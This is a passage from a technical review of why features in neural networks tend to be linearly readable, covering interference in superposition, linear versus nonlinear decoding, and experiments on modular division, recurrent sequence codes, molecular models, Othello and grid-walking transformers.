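For the "cat" and "happy" vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1), this formula gives (1, −1) and (0, 1), the same reading vectors as in the original example. h_i is called the leverage of the feature, and the squared interference that remains adds up to 1/h_i − 1. Both features have a leverage of 1, so no interference remains. The leverages of all features always add up to d, so when there are many more features than dimensions, most leverages must be small. The total interference is lowest when the leverages are all equal.

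Random vectors come within 0.05 per cent of that minimum, but trained ones have more interference. Borobia and colleagues examined 40 matrices from published models, 24 from sparse autoencoders and 16 from MLP output weights. Even with the best reading vectors, all 40 had more interference than random matrices of the same shape, at 0.6 to 20 per cent above the minimum. Once enough features are active, at least one can no longer be read by any linear rule in the worst case. The trained matrices reached this point with 4 to 40 fewer active features than the random ones. Autoencoders trained on a randomly initialised copy of one model came within 0.7 per cent of the minimum, so the excess seems to come from what models learn. It may not be a defect, since less interference for common or important features than for others can be useful in a network, and the worst case may never occur in text.

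### What nonlinear decoding would gain

Barin-Pacela and colleagues illustrate the gap with a million features, 100 of which are active. Without constants, the formulas give 920 dimensions for nonlinear decoding and 20,000 for linear decoding. A residual stream with 4,096 dimensions would then be wide enough for nonlinear decoding but much too narrow for linear decoding. The example overstates the contrast, because the constants are unknown and the figure of 20,000 is for readers that work for every active set.

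For typical sets, the quadratic gap disappears because the number of dimensions linear readers need, (2k/ε²) ln m, grows in proportion to k, as it does for a nonlinear decoder. Linear readers are still less accurate. Reducing their permitted error from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the requirement in the worked example from 5,500 dimensions to 138,000. A nonlinear decoder recovers the values exactly, and in experiments by Barin-Pacela and colleagues it began to succeed at about 2k ln(m/k) dimensions, or 1,000 in the worked example. By these formulas, a stream with 4,096 dimensions and a million features could have about 37 active at once for linear readers with an error of 0.5, and about 250 for a nonlinear decoder.

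Linear readers have less capacity than the nonlinear decoder, but they are faster. Reading one feature takes one dot product, whatever else is active. The nonlinear decoder has to work out all the active features together, over many rounds, even if the network needs just one of them. This extra computation is useful only when the network is short of dimensions. Such a network might use a partial version, such as estimating a few strong features and subtracting them before it reads a weak one.

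Experiments so far suggest that nonlinear decoders read features more accurately than linear ones, but often only slightly. Barin-Pacela and colleagues created artificial activations from up to 10,000 features, trained decoders on some combinations of active features and tested them on others. A nonlinear decoder that was given the true representation vectors was right about 97 per cent of the time, however many features there were. With up to 500 features, a nonlinear decoder that had to learn the vectors reached 92 per cent and a linear probe 83 per cent. With many more features, the learned vectors were so inaccurate that this decoder did worse than the probe. The probe's errors came partly from its limited capacity and partly from the training data, which let it rely on features that happened to accompany the right one. On eight text classification tasks with activations from Gemma 2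 2B, the learned decoder averaged 95.8 per cent and the linear probe 95.6, so linear readers miss very little of the broad properties tested there.

Vompa compared sparse autoencoders that detect features in one step with versions that refine their estimates over several rounds. Replacing the activations in one layer of Qwen3-4B with the one-step reconstruction raised the model's loss by 0.100. A version that repeatedly found the strongest remaining feature and subtracted it raised the loss by 0.041. Another version, which adjusted all its estimates together for 16 rounds, raised it by 0.132. Vompa attributes the difference to a few very strong features in the language model's activations, which the subtracting version removes before they distort the rest.

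The figures above all hold k fixed. If each feature is instead active with a fixed probability p, then k = pm, and even with nonlinear decoding the number of features grows only in proportion to width, as it did in the toy networks of 2022. The nonlinear requirement becomes d = 2pm ln(1/p), which allows about 1,000 features per dimension at any width when p = 50/1,000,000. Linear readers that work for typical sets allow about 180 per dimension in the worked example, and slightly fewer in wider streams. If they have to work for every set, the number of features grows only about as fast as the square root of the width.

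### Computing with packed features

An MLP layer has to compute new features as well as read old ones. Suppose it must determine, for every pair among a million features, whether both are present. With one neuron per pair, this would take about 500 billion neurons. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, each neuron instead adds up a random subset of the features and subtracts 1, so it gives an output only if at least two of them are present. A later reader can then check whether "French" and "legal text" are both present by averaging the outputs of the neurons whose subsets include both. Other active features trigger some of these neurons too, but if few features are active, the average is close to 1 when both are present and close to 0 otherwise.

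When the input features are already packed into the stream, the number of neurons needed grows about as fast as √m. This growth rate describes very large m and is little help in estimating the number needed at realistic sizes. Shi and colleagues calculate that, for a million features, a logarithmic factor in the version with unpacked inputs is about 25 billion.

This kind of computation on packed features is reliable only if the features are linearly accessible in the strict sense, although linear separability is enough for a single neuron that acts as a switch. The paper constructs two features, each linearly separable, for which no MLP layer can make "both present" linearly separable, because present and absent cases can lie arbitrarily close together. If each reading is within a small error of its true value, two neurons are enough to compute "both present".

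Small errors also build up from layer to layer. The paper's network therefore alternates layers that compute with layers that only remove interference, by pushing readings near 0 or 1 closer to those values. With this design, a network of width d can imitate a logical circuit with about d^1.5 features at each step, through a very large number of steps, on all but a negligible fraction of sparse inputs.

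Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, used a counting argument to prove a limit on how many features a network can compute in superposition. Suppose that, with the right weights, a network can compute any ordered list of m′ pairs. There are at least m′! such lists, so the weights need about m′ log m′ bits to specify which one the network computes. If the network has a fixed number of layers, with n neurons each and a few bits per weight, its weights hold on the order of n² bits, so n must be at least of order √(m′ log m′). Such a network can therefore compute at most about n²/log n features, although n dimensions can store exponentially many. For example, an ordinary MLP layer of Domyn Edge's size has about 50 million weights. At eight bits each, it could not compute an arbitrary list of more than about 18 million pairs.

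The limit doesn't conflict with the layer that handles all pairs with about √m neurons, because that layer always computes the same list, so its weights don't have to single out one list among many. Adler and Shavit also gave a construction that comes close to their limit. It gives the two inputs of each pair the same random set of neurons, so their signals add up and exceed a threshold only if both are present. They report that later work found this arrangement in small networks trained by gradient descent. But the construction assumes that at most two features are active. Extending it to k active features multiplies the number of neurons by a factor that grows like 2^k, which is impractical for k = 50.

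It has been harder to show that trained networks compute more features than they have neurons. In 2025 Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply ReLU separately to each of 100 rarely active features. Its error was lower than if it had handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest. In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) traced this advantage to a side effect of the design, which mixed a little of each feature into the targets for the others. They found that the advantage disappeared without this mixing.

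Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the mixing and changed the loss in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*. The network again handled only half of the 100 features when trained with squared error, but it handled all of them when trained with the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors much more heavily. According to Shi and colleagues, each feature used 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons and each neuron served 10 to 12 features, although the outputs were only about 81 per cent as strong as they should have been.

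Borobia and colleagues found a similar contrast in 400 small networks. Networks trained on squared error had 19 to 32 times the minimum interference, and linear reading could fail with a single active feature. When the loss used the fourth power of the error instead, interference was within 0.02 per cent of the minimum, and in the widest networks, which had 400 neurons, linear reading worked with up to about ten features active at once. Language models train on a different loss, which depends on the probability they give to the next token, so it penalises a misread feature only as far as the misreading changes that probability.

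## Experiments on what readers require

If features are linear because linear components read them, then changing those components should change how the network stores the features. Most experiments leave the components unchanged and test another prediction, such as which version of a feature is linear. In all of these experiments, researchers must also consider a rival explanation, that the training procedure makes features linear.

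### The preferences of gradient descent

A large network can usually fit its training data with many different settings of its weights. Gradient descent tends to end at particular ones, even when the loss is the same for all of them, and researchers call this tendency its implicit bias. Suppose a model with two weights has to satisfy w · (1, 2) = 5. The weights (5, 0), (−1, 3) and (1, 2) all do. But the gradient always lies along (1, 2), so weights that start at (0, 0) end at (1, 2), which is the shortest solution.

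In 2024, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues used a bias of this kind to argue that gradient descent makes the vectors of related concepts parallel. Saurez and colleagues contrast that account with their own, in which the architecture determines the form features must take and training determines only how the network learns them.

The two accounts are hard to separate. In the example, gradient descent is biased toward (1, 2) only because the model uses its weights in a dot product with (1, 2), so the bias comes from both the optimiser and the architecture. Lee and colleagues even describe the 2024 result as showing that architectural choices, such as the softmax, promote linear structure.

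Features might be linear because the components that read them are linear or because of the training procedure, and each explanation suggests a different experiment. To test the first, one could replace a linear reader with a nonlinear one and leave the training procedure alone. If the explanation is right, features that only this reader uses should then be able to become nonlinear. To test the second, one could keep the readers and change the optimiser, the starting weights or the weight decay, which should change how linear the features are if the training procedure is responsible. The experiments described here include some of the first kind but none of the second.

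### A nonlinear head for modular division

Saurez and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to divide whole numbers modulo 97, where a ÷ b is the number that, multiplied by b, leaves remainder a after division by 97. They replaced the usual unembedding with an MLP, which turned the transformer's final vector into scores for the possible answers. They also trained a linear probe on the same vectors, without letting its errors affect the transformer. The MLP got about 95 per cent of the validation problems right, and the linear probe got about 20 per cent. Guessing would get about 1 per cent.

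With some random seeds, the linear probe succeeded even though the network's head was nonlinear. These were exactly the runs in which the embeddings formed circles. Networks that learn modular arithmetic often place the numbers on circles, so that the operation becomes a rotation. Researchers call this Fourier structure, after the sines and cosines involved. For division, the numbers have to follow the order of successive powers of a suitable number. Modulo 7, for instance, the successive powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and then 1 again, and dividing means stepping back round this circle. Since 6 is three steps from 1 and 2 is two steps from 1, 6 ÷ 2 is one step from 1, which is 3.

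Saurez and colleagues concluded that linear readers force features to be directional, while nonlinear readers allow directional features but don't require them. The claim about nonlinear readers is well supported, because a single run with scores of 95 and 20 per cent is enough to show that an MLP head can use an answer that is mostly not linearly readable. Saurez and colleagues report no matching run with a linear head, so the claim about linear readers is untested here.

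We would learn almost nothing about the last layer from such a run, because a linear head that gets 95 per cent of the answers right is itself a linear probe with that score. It would be more useful to test whether a linear head makes circles more common in the embeddings, two layers earlier. That requires counting the runs with circles under each kind of head, and Saurez and colleagues give neither the number of seeds nor the share that formed circles. The match between circles and successful probes also adds little, because a linear classifier can identify the answer once it lies on a circle in the final vector, as with the days of the week.

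This experiment changed only the head. The queries, keys, values and MLP input weights still took dot products with the stream in every run, so the network always had linear readers for a and b. The scattered embeddings may have suited those readers well. If the stream has at least 97 dimensions, every number can have a linearly independent direction, and a dot product can then return any property of the number. By contrast, only the head had to read the quotient from the final vector, so the quotient could stay implicit until the head's hidden layer, as the premise about timing allows.

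The experiment only partly distinguishes between the two explanations. It counts against the idea that gradient descent makes the answer linear regardless of what reads it. But the 2024 argument also assumes a linear unembedding, so it doesn't apply to a network with an MLP head. The failed probe is therefore consistent with both explanations. Some seeds formed circles anyway, so circles don't require a linear head. Those circles might come from the inner readers, weight decay or some other bias of training.

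In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) studied networks with an ordinary linear head on a similar task, addition modulo 113. They tracked the head and a separately trained linear probe throughout training. Networks on such tasks often fit their training examples long before they can solve new ones. They found that the representation was already improving gradually during this period, while the head still overfit the training examples. Their task and modulus differ from those of Saurez and colleagues, so this result can't replace the missing control. It suggests that a comparison between heads should test the probe throughout training, not only at the end.

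A better version of the experiment would train both kinds of head from the same starting weights, over many seeds, and then repeat the runs with a different optimiser or weight decay. If circles were equally common under both heads, the linear head would contribute little to their formation. Some methods for training image models put an MLP or a decoder between the representation and the loss and discard it after training, which makes them convenient for comparing heads of different depths.

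### Sequences stored by magnitude

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found the onion-like code that Lee and colleagues list as a counterexample. A recurrent network takes in one token at a time and updates a single vector, its state, at every step. They used gated recurrent units (GRUs), in which numbers between 0 and 1, called gates, set how much of each new input enters the state. The networks received up to nine random tokens from a set of 30 and then had to repeat them in order. While repeating them, each network received its previous output as its next input.

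The smallest networks closed their gates gradually, so each token entered the state at a smaller scale than the one before. Suppose for simplicity that the scale falls by a factor of ten each time, and let e_A and e_B be perpendicular vectors for the tokens A and B. The sequence B, A, B then gives the state

e_B + 0.1 e_A + 0.01 e_B = 1.01 e_B + 0.1 e_A

B has the largest coefficient, so the output layer picks B. The network receives B as its next input and subtracts e_B from the state, which leaves 0.1 e_A + 0.01 e_B. Now A has the largest coefficient, so the output layer picks A, and the network continues to remove one layer of the onion at each step.

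This is similar to the packed code that Elhage and colleagues described in 2022. The digits of 1.01 encode that B was in the first and third positions, but no linear reader can extract a middle digit. Earlier tokens obscure later ones until the network removes the earlier ones.

Csordás and colleagues tested this account by editing the state after the last input and checking whether the network then repeated the edited sequence. For a linear code, they learned a rotation of the state, assigned each rotated coordinate to at most one position, and swapped in the coordinates for some positions from another sequence. They also tried this with pairs of neighbouring tokens in place of single ones. For a magnitude code, they subtracted the old token's vector and added the new one's, at a scale that depended on the position. The table gives the average success over five runs, in per cent:

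| Dimensions of the state | Task accuracy | Linear edit, single tokens | Linear edit, pairs | Magnitude edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 95 | 0 | 1 | 83 |
| 64 | 97 | 0 | 1 | 87 |
| 128 | 100 | 1 | 54 | 89 |
| 256 | 100 | 18 | 97 | 91 |
| 512 | 100 | 91 | 100 | 95 |
| 1,024 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94 |

For the two smallest sizes, only the magnitude edit worked. When Csordás and colleagues stopped it from adjusting the scale to the position, its success fell to 21 per cent. The high scores for large networks in the last column are less informative. These networks clearly have linear codes, and Csordás and colleagues suspect that the magnitude edit works on them because they also close their gates in sequence, which the edit can reproduce.

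The usual check for nonlinear codes would have missed this one, because neither a linear probe nor an MLP probe recovered the whole sequence at once on the 64-dimensional networks. That failure could easily have been mistaken for evidence that the information wasn't there. But a probe that removed one token at a time, as the network does, recovered the sequence almost perfectly.

Csordás and colleagues also trained small networks that did not receive their previous outputs while repeating the sequence, and this control gives the most useful result for the argument from readers. These networks solved the task too, and they stored each position in its own linear subspace. A lack of space therefore can't be the whole reason for the magnitude code. There are 270 combinations of token and position, far more than the 64 dimensions available, but networks of the same size stored them linearly when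 they had no feedback to help them peel off the layers.

Both kinds of network read their state through matrices, since the gates and the output layer all begin with dot products. The networks differed in when the decoder needed each token and what help it had by then. With feedback, the output layer needs only the next token, which is the largest component at that moment, so a set of dot products can identify it. Without feedback, the network has no easy way to remove the earlier tokens. This comparison supports the premise about timing better than any other experiment here. It also shows that little can be inferred from a linear first step, since the same kind of first step went with a linear code in one case and a magnitude code in the other.

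Gradient descent gave small networks a magnitude code when the decoder had feedback and a linear code when it did not. This also counts against the training procedure as the whole explanation for linear features. If gradient descent generally favors linear codes, we would still need to explain why feedback overrides that preference. However, feedback changes the gradients as well as what the decoder requires, and no network in this study had a nonlinear reader.

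It is unknown whether transformers use such a code. Normalisation would not prevent it, because it preserves the ratios between the layers. Attention would be a bigger obstacle, because it averages several onions together, which mixes their layers. Csordás and colleagues suspect that magnitude codes could arise in transformers but did not test this. They also point out that the code suits only tasks that use items in order or in reverse.

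### Molecules and the training target

*Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (Steier, 2026) compared linear and MLP probes on MACE and several other models of molecules. MACE predicts the properties of molecules and materials. It builds its features from tensor products, which multiply the components of one vector by those of another. Networks that multiply features together might store more of them nonlinearly, so MACE is a natural model to test.

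The probes had to predict the gap in energy between a molecule's highest occupied and lowest unoccupied electron orbitals. This gap depends partly on which atoms the molecule contains and partly on their arrangement. To isolate the arrangement, Steier used linear regression to remove from each model's vectors whatever the molecule's composition could predict, and trained the probes on the remainder. The scores are values of R², the share of the variation in the gap that a probe accounts for:

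| Model | Trained to predict | Linear probe | MLP probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaiNN | Orbital gap | 0.534 | 0.833 |
| ViSNet | Orbital gap | 0.468 | 0.789 |
| MACE, large and varied data | Energy and forces | 0.363 | 0.753 |
| SchNet | Energy | 0.260 | 0.470 |
| DimeNet++ | Energy | 0.241 | 0.345 |
| MACE, small molecules only | Energy | 0.100 | 0.439 |

Tensor products don't prevent a feature from being linearly accessible, although Steier attributes the apparently nonlinear code in the last row to them. When Steier trained the same MACE architecture on the orbital gap itself, a linear probe scored 0.439, coincidentally the same as the MLP probe in the table. PaiNN and ViSNet, which don't use tensor products, also have differences between their two probes (0.299 and 0.321) almost as large as MACE's 0.339.

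The MLP scores may also be too high. In another test, Steier used probes to predict a molecule's average atomic mass, which depends only on composition, from vectors whose composition had been removed by linear regression. Linear probes scored about zero, as they should. Gradient-boosted trees, a flexible nonlinear method, scored between 0.68 and 0.95, because the regression leaves nonlinear traces of the composition behind. An MLP probe could use the same traces to rebuild the composition, which alone accounts for 0.389 of the variation in the orbital gap. The probe could then get most of the way to 0.439 without using any information about how the atoms are arranged. Steier therefore recommends linear probes for vectors treated this way.

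The change of training target is more relevant to readers. A network trained on energy has no output that needs the orbital gap, so the argument from readers gives no reason to expect the gap to be linearly accessible there. Training on the gap gives the output layers a use for it, and the linear score rose from about 0.1 to 0.439 for MACE and from 0.310 to 0.533 for PaiNN. But PaiNN's linear score for a molecule's vibrational energy, which is more closely tied to total energy, was higher after training on energy (0.248) than on the gap (0.188). In ViSNet, the score for the gap also rose towards the output, from 0.361 after the first layer to 0.467 after the last and 0.504 in the output network.

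These results fit the idea that networks make a feature linearly accessible where something needs it. But Steier gives no MLP scores for MACE trained on the gap or for PaiNN trained on energy. Without those scores, we can't tell whether the new target changed the format of the information or just led the network to learn more of it. The MACE comparison is also flawed because Steier took the vectors from differently named layers in the two versions, though the PaiNN vectors came from the same layer. Neither comparison separates the explanations, because a new target changes both what the readers need and what gradient descent optimises.

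### Othello and the player to move

Linear probes on the Othello model can tell the player's own pieces from the opponent's, but not black from white. The model is therefore a test of which features the argument from readers would expect to be linear. It comes from *Emergent World Representations* (2022) and is a GPT with eight layers and a 512-dimensional residual stream, trained to predict legal moves. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, compared probes at eight successive points in the stream, numbered from 0 to 7. These are the accuracies at four of them, in per cent:

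| Probe and labels | Point 0 | Point 1 | Point 4 | Point 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white, empty | 62.2 | 74.8 | 75.0 | 74.8 |
| Nonlinear: black, white, empty | 63.4 | 88.6 | 97.5 | 98.7 |
| Linear: mine, yours, empty | 90.9 | 94.8 | 99.0 | 99.6 |

Always guessing the most common state of each square at that stage of the game would score 61.8 per cent. Slightly fewer than half the squares are empty on average over a game, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the others at random would score about 73 per cent. The linear probe in the first row scored 75 per cent, so it was learning almost nothing about colour.

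The argument from readers gives a reason why a model trained on Othello would represent pieces as "mine" and "yours" rather than black and white. A move in Othello is legal if it traps a row of the opponent's pieces between the new piece and another of the player's own. This rule is the same for both players in terms of "mine" and "yours", but in terms of black and white it changes with every move. A transformer applies the same weights at every position in the game, so a reading vector for "black" would pick out the player's own pieces on one move and the opponent's on the next. A neuron that detects trapped rows can therefore use a fixed reading vector only if it reads "mine" or "yours".

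This reasoning came after the result. Olah had earlier predicted only that some linear set of features might exist, and the 2023 paper just thanks him for pointing out what the result meant for the linear representation hypothesis.

Nanda and colleagues tested edits along these directions in 1,000 positions. They changed the colour of one piece by adding the corresponding direction to the stream at each layer, then compared the model's top moves with the legal moves on the edited board. The average number of errors was 0.10, compared with 2.72 without an edit and 0.12 for the earlier edits based on a nonlinear probe, so simply adding a vector worked as well as the more elaborate method. Removing a piece worked even better, with 0.02 errors.

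They also found a linear feature that records which pieces the latest move flipped, and this feature had not needed relabelling. When they subtracted its direction for one such piece, the errors measured against the board without that flip fell from 1.69 to 0.49. Some attention heads attended only to the current player's earlier moves and others only to the opponent's, so the distinction between the players also appears in how the model gathers information.

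The model also uses information other than the board. Late in the game, it often had the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the full board, perhaps because simpler rules are enough when few squares are empty. Edits to the board still worked at that stage, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without an edit. Other networks learn board features too. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including Mistral and Qwen2.5, and found that these features were highly similar across the models.

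Nanda and colleagues suggested that linear features might emerge because matrix multiplication lets each neuron extract a different set of them, but they left a full explanation to future work. Their experiment could not provide one because the readers were linear throughout, and we would expect the same success if gradient descent simply preferred linear codes. Either way, explaining why "mine" was linear and "black" wasn't requires considering what the later layers do with the board.

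### Walkers on a grid

*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) follows a linear feature from the layer that writes it to the layers that use it. A walker moves left, right, up or down on a grid and must reach a given endpoint after exactly 20 steps. Some walkers had one endpoint, some had two, and some had to avoid obstacles. Transformers with one or two layers saw up to eight moves and had to predict the next one. There were 36 of them, one for each combination of walker and architecture, and their predictions were close to the best possible for all three kinds of walker.

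After t moves, the walker's future depends only on its position (x, y) and the time. The attention heads in the first layer built a version of this by averaging. Each move had its own value vector, with opposite moves at opposite ends of a plane, and the heads attended almost equally to all the moves so far. For the moves right, right, up and left, the steps sum to (1, 1), so the average is (0.25, 0.25), which is the position divided by t. Each position in the sequence also contributed its own vector, and the average of these vectors encoded roughly the logarithm of the time.

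The study reports an R² for each network to show how well these three features (x/t, y/t and log t) matched the activations. It was between 0.84 and 0.99 after the attention layer, but between 0.08 and 0.86 after the MLP. The description of the method indicates that these scores come from predicting the activations from the features, not the features from the activations. If so, a low score means that the three features no longer account for most of the vector, because the MLP has added other things. A dot product might still recover the features perfectly. The MLP added what the unembedding needed, since the quantities that determine the next move's log-odds were almost perfectly linearly readable after it.

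The study also trained 60 recurrent networks on the same data with the same optimiser. Apart from some small networks on the grid with obstacles, they predicted about as well as the transformers. In networks of moderate width, linear probes could recover the position and time from the state almost perfectly. But these features accounted for only 48 to 79 per cent of the variation in the states, so much of the variation came from something else. Architecture therefore affected how cleanly the networks represented the features, but hardly affected whether a linear reader could find them. Since every network had linear readers and the same optimiser, the comparison can't show whether the readers or the optimiser made the features readable.

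The argument from readers fits the obstacle results less well. The study placed the obstacles so that a walker at (−2, 0), (0, 0) or (2, 0) moves up or down with equal probability. In a one-layer transformer, only the MLP and the unembedding use the vector after attention, and they use it only to predict the next move. That prediction doesn't require distinguishing the three positions, but the attention output still kept them apart along a straight line. This is probably because averaging the moves produces x/t for every walk, and merging three particular values of it would take extra computation. In that case, the straight line comes from the arithmetic of the layer that writes the feature, the first of three reasons Elhage and colleagues gave in 2022 for expecting linear features.
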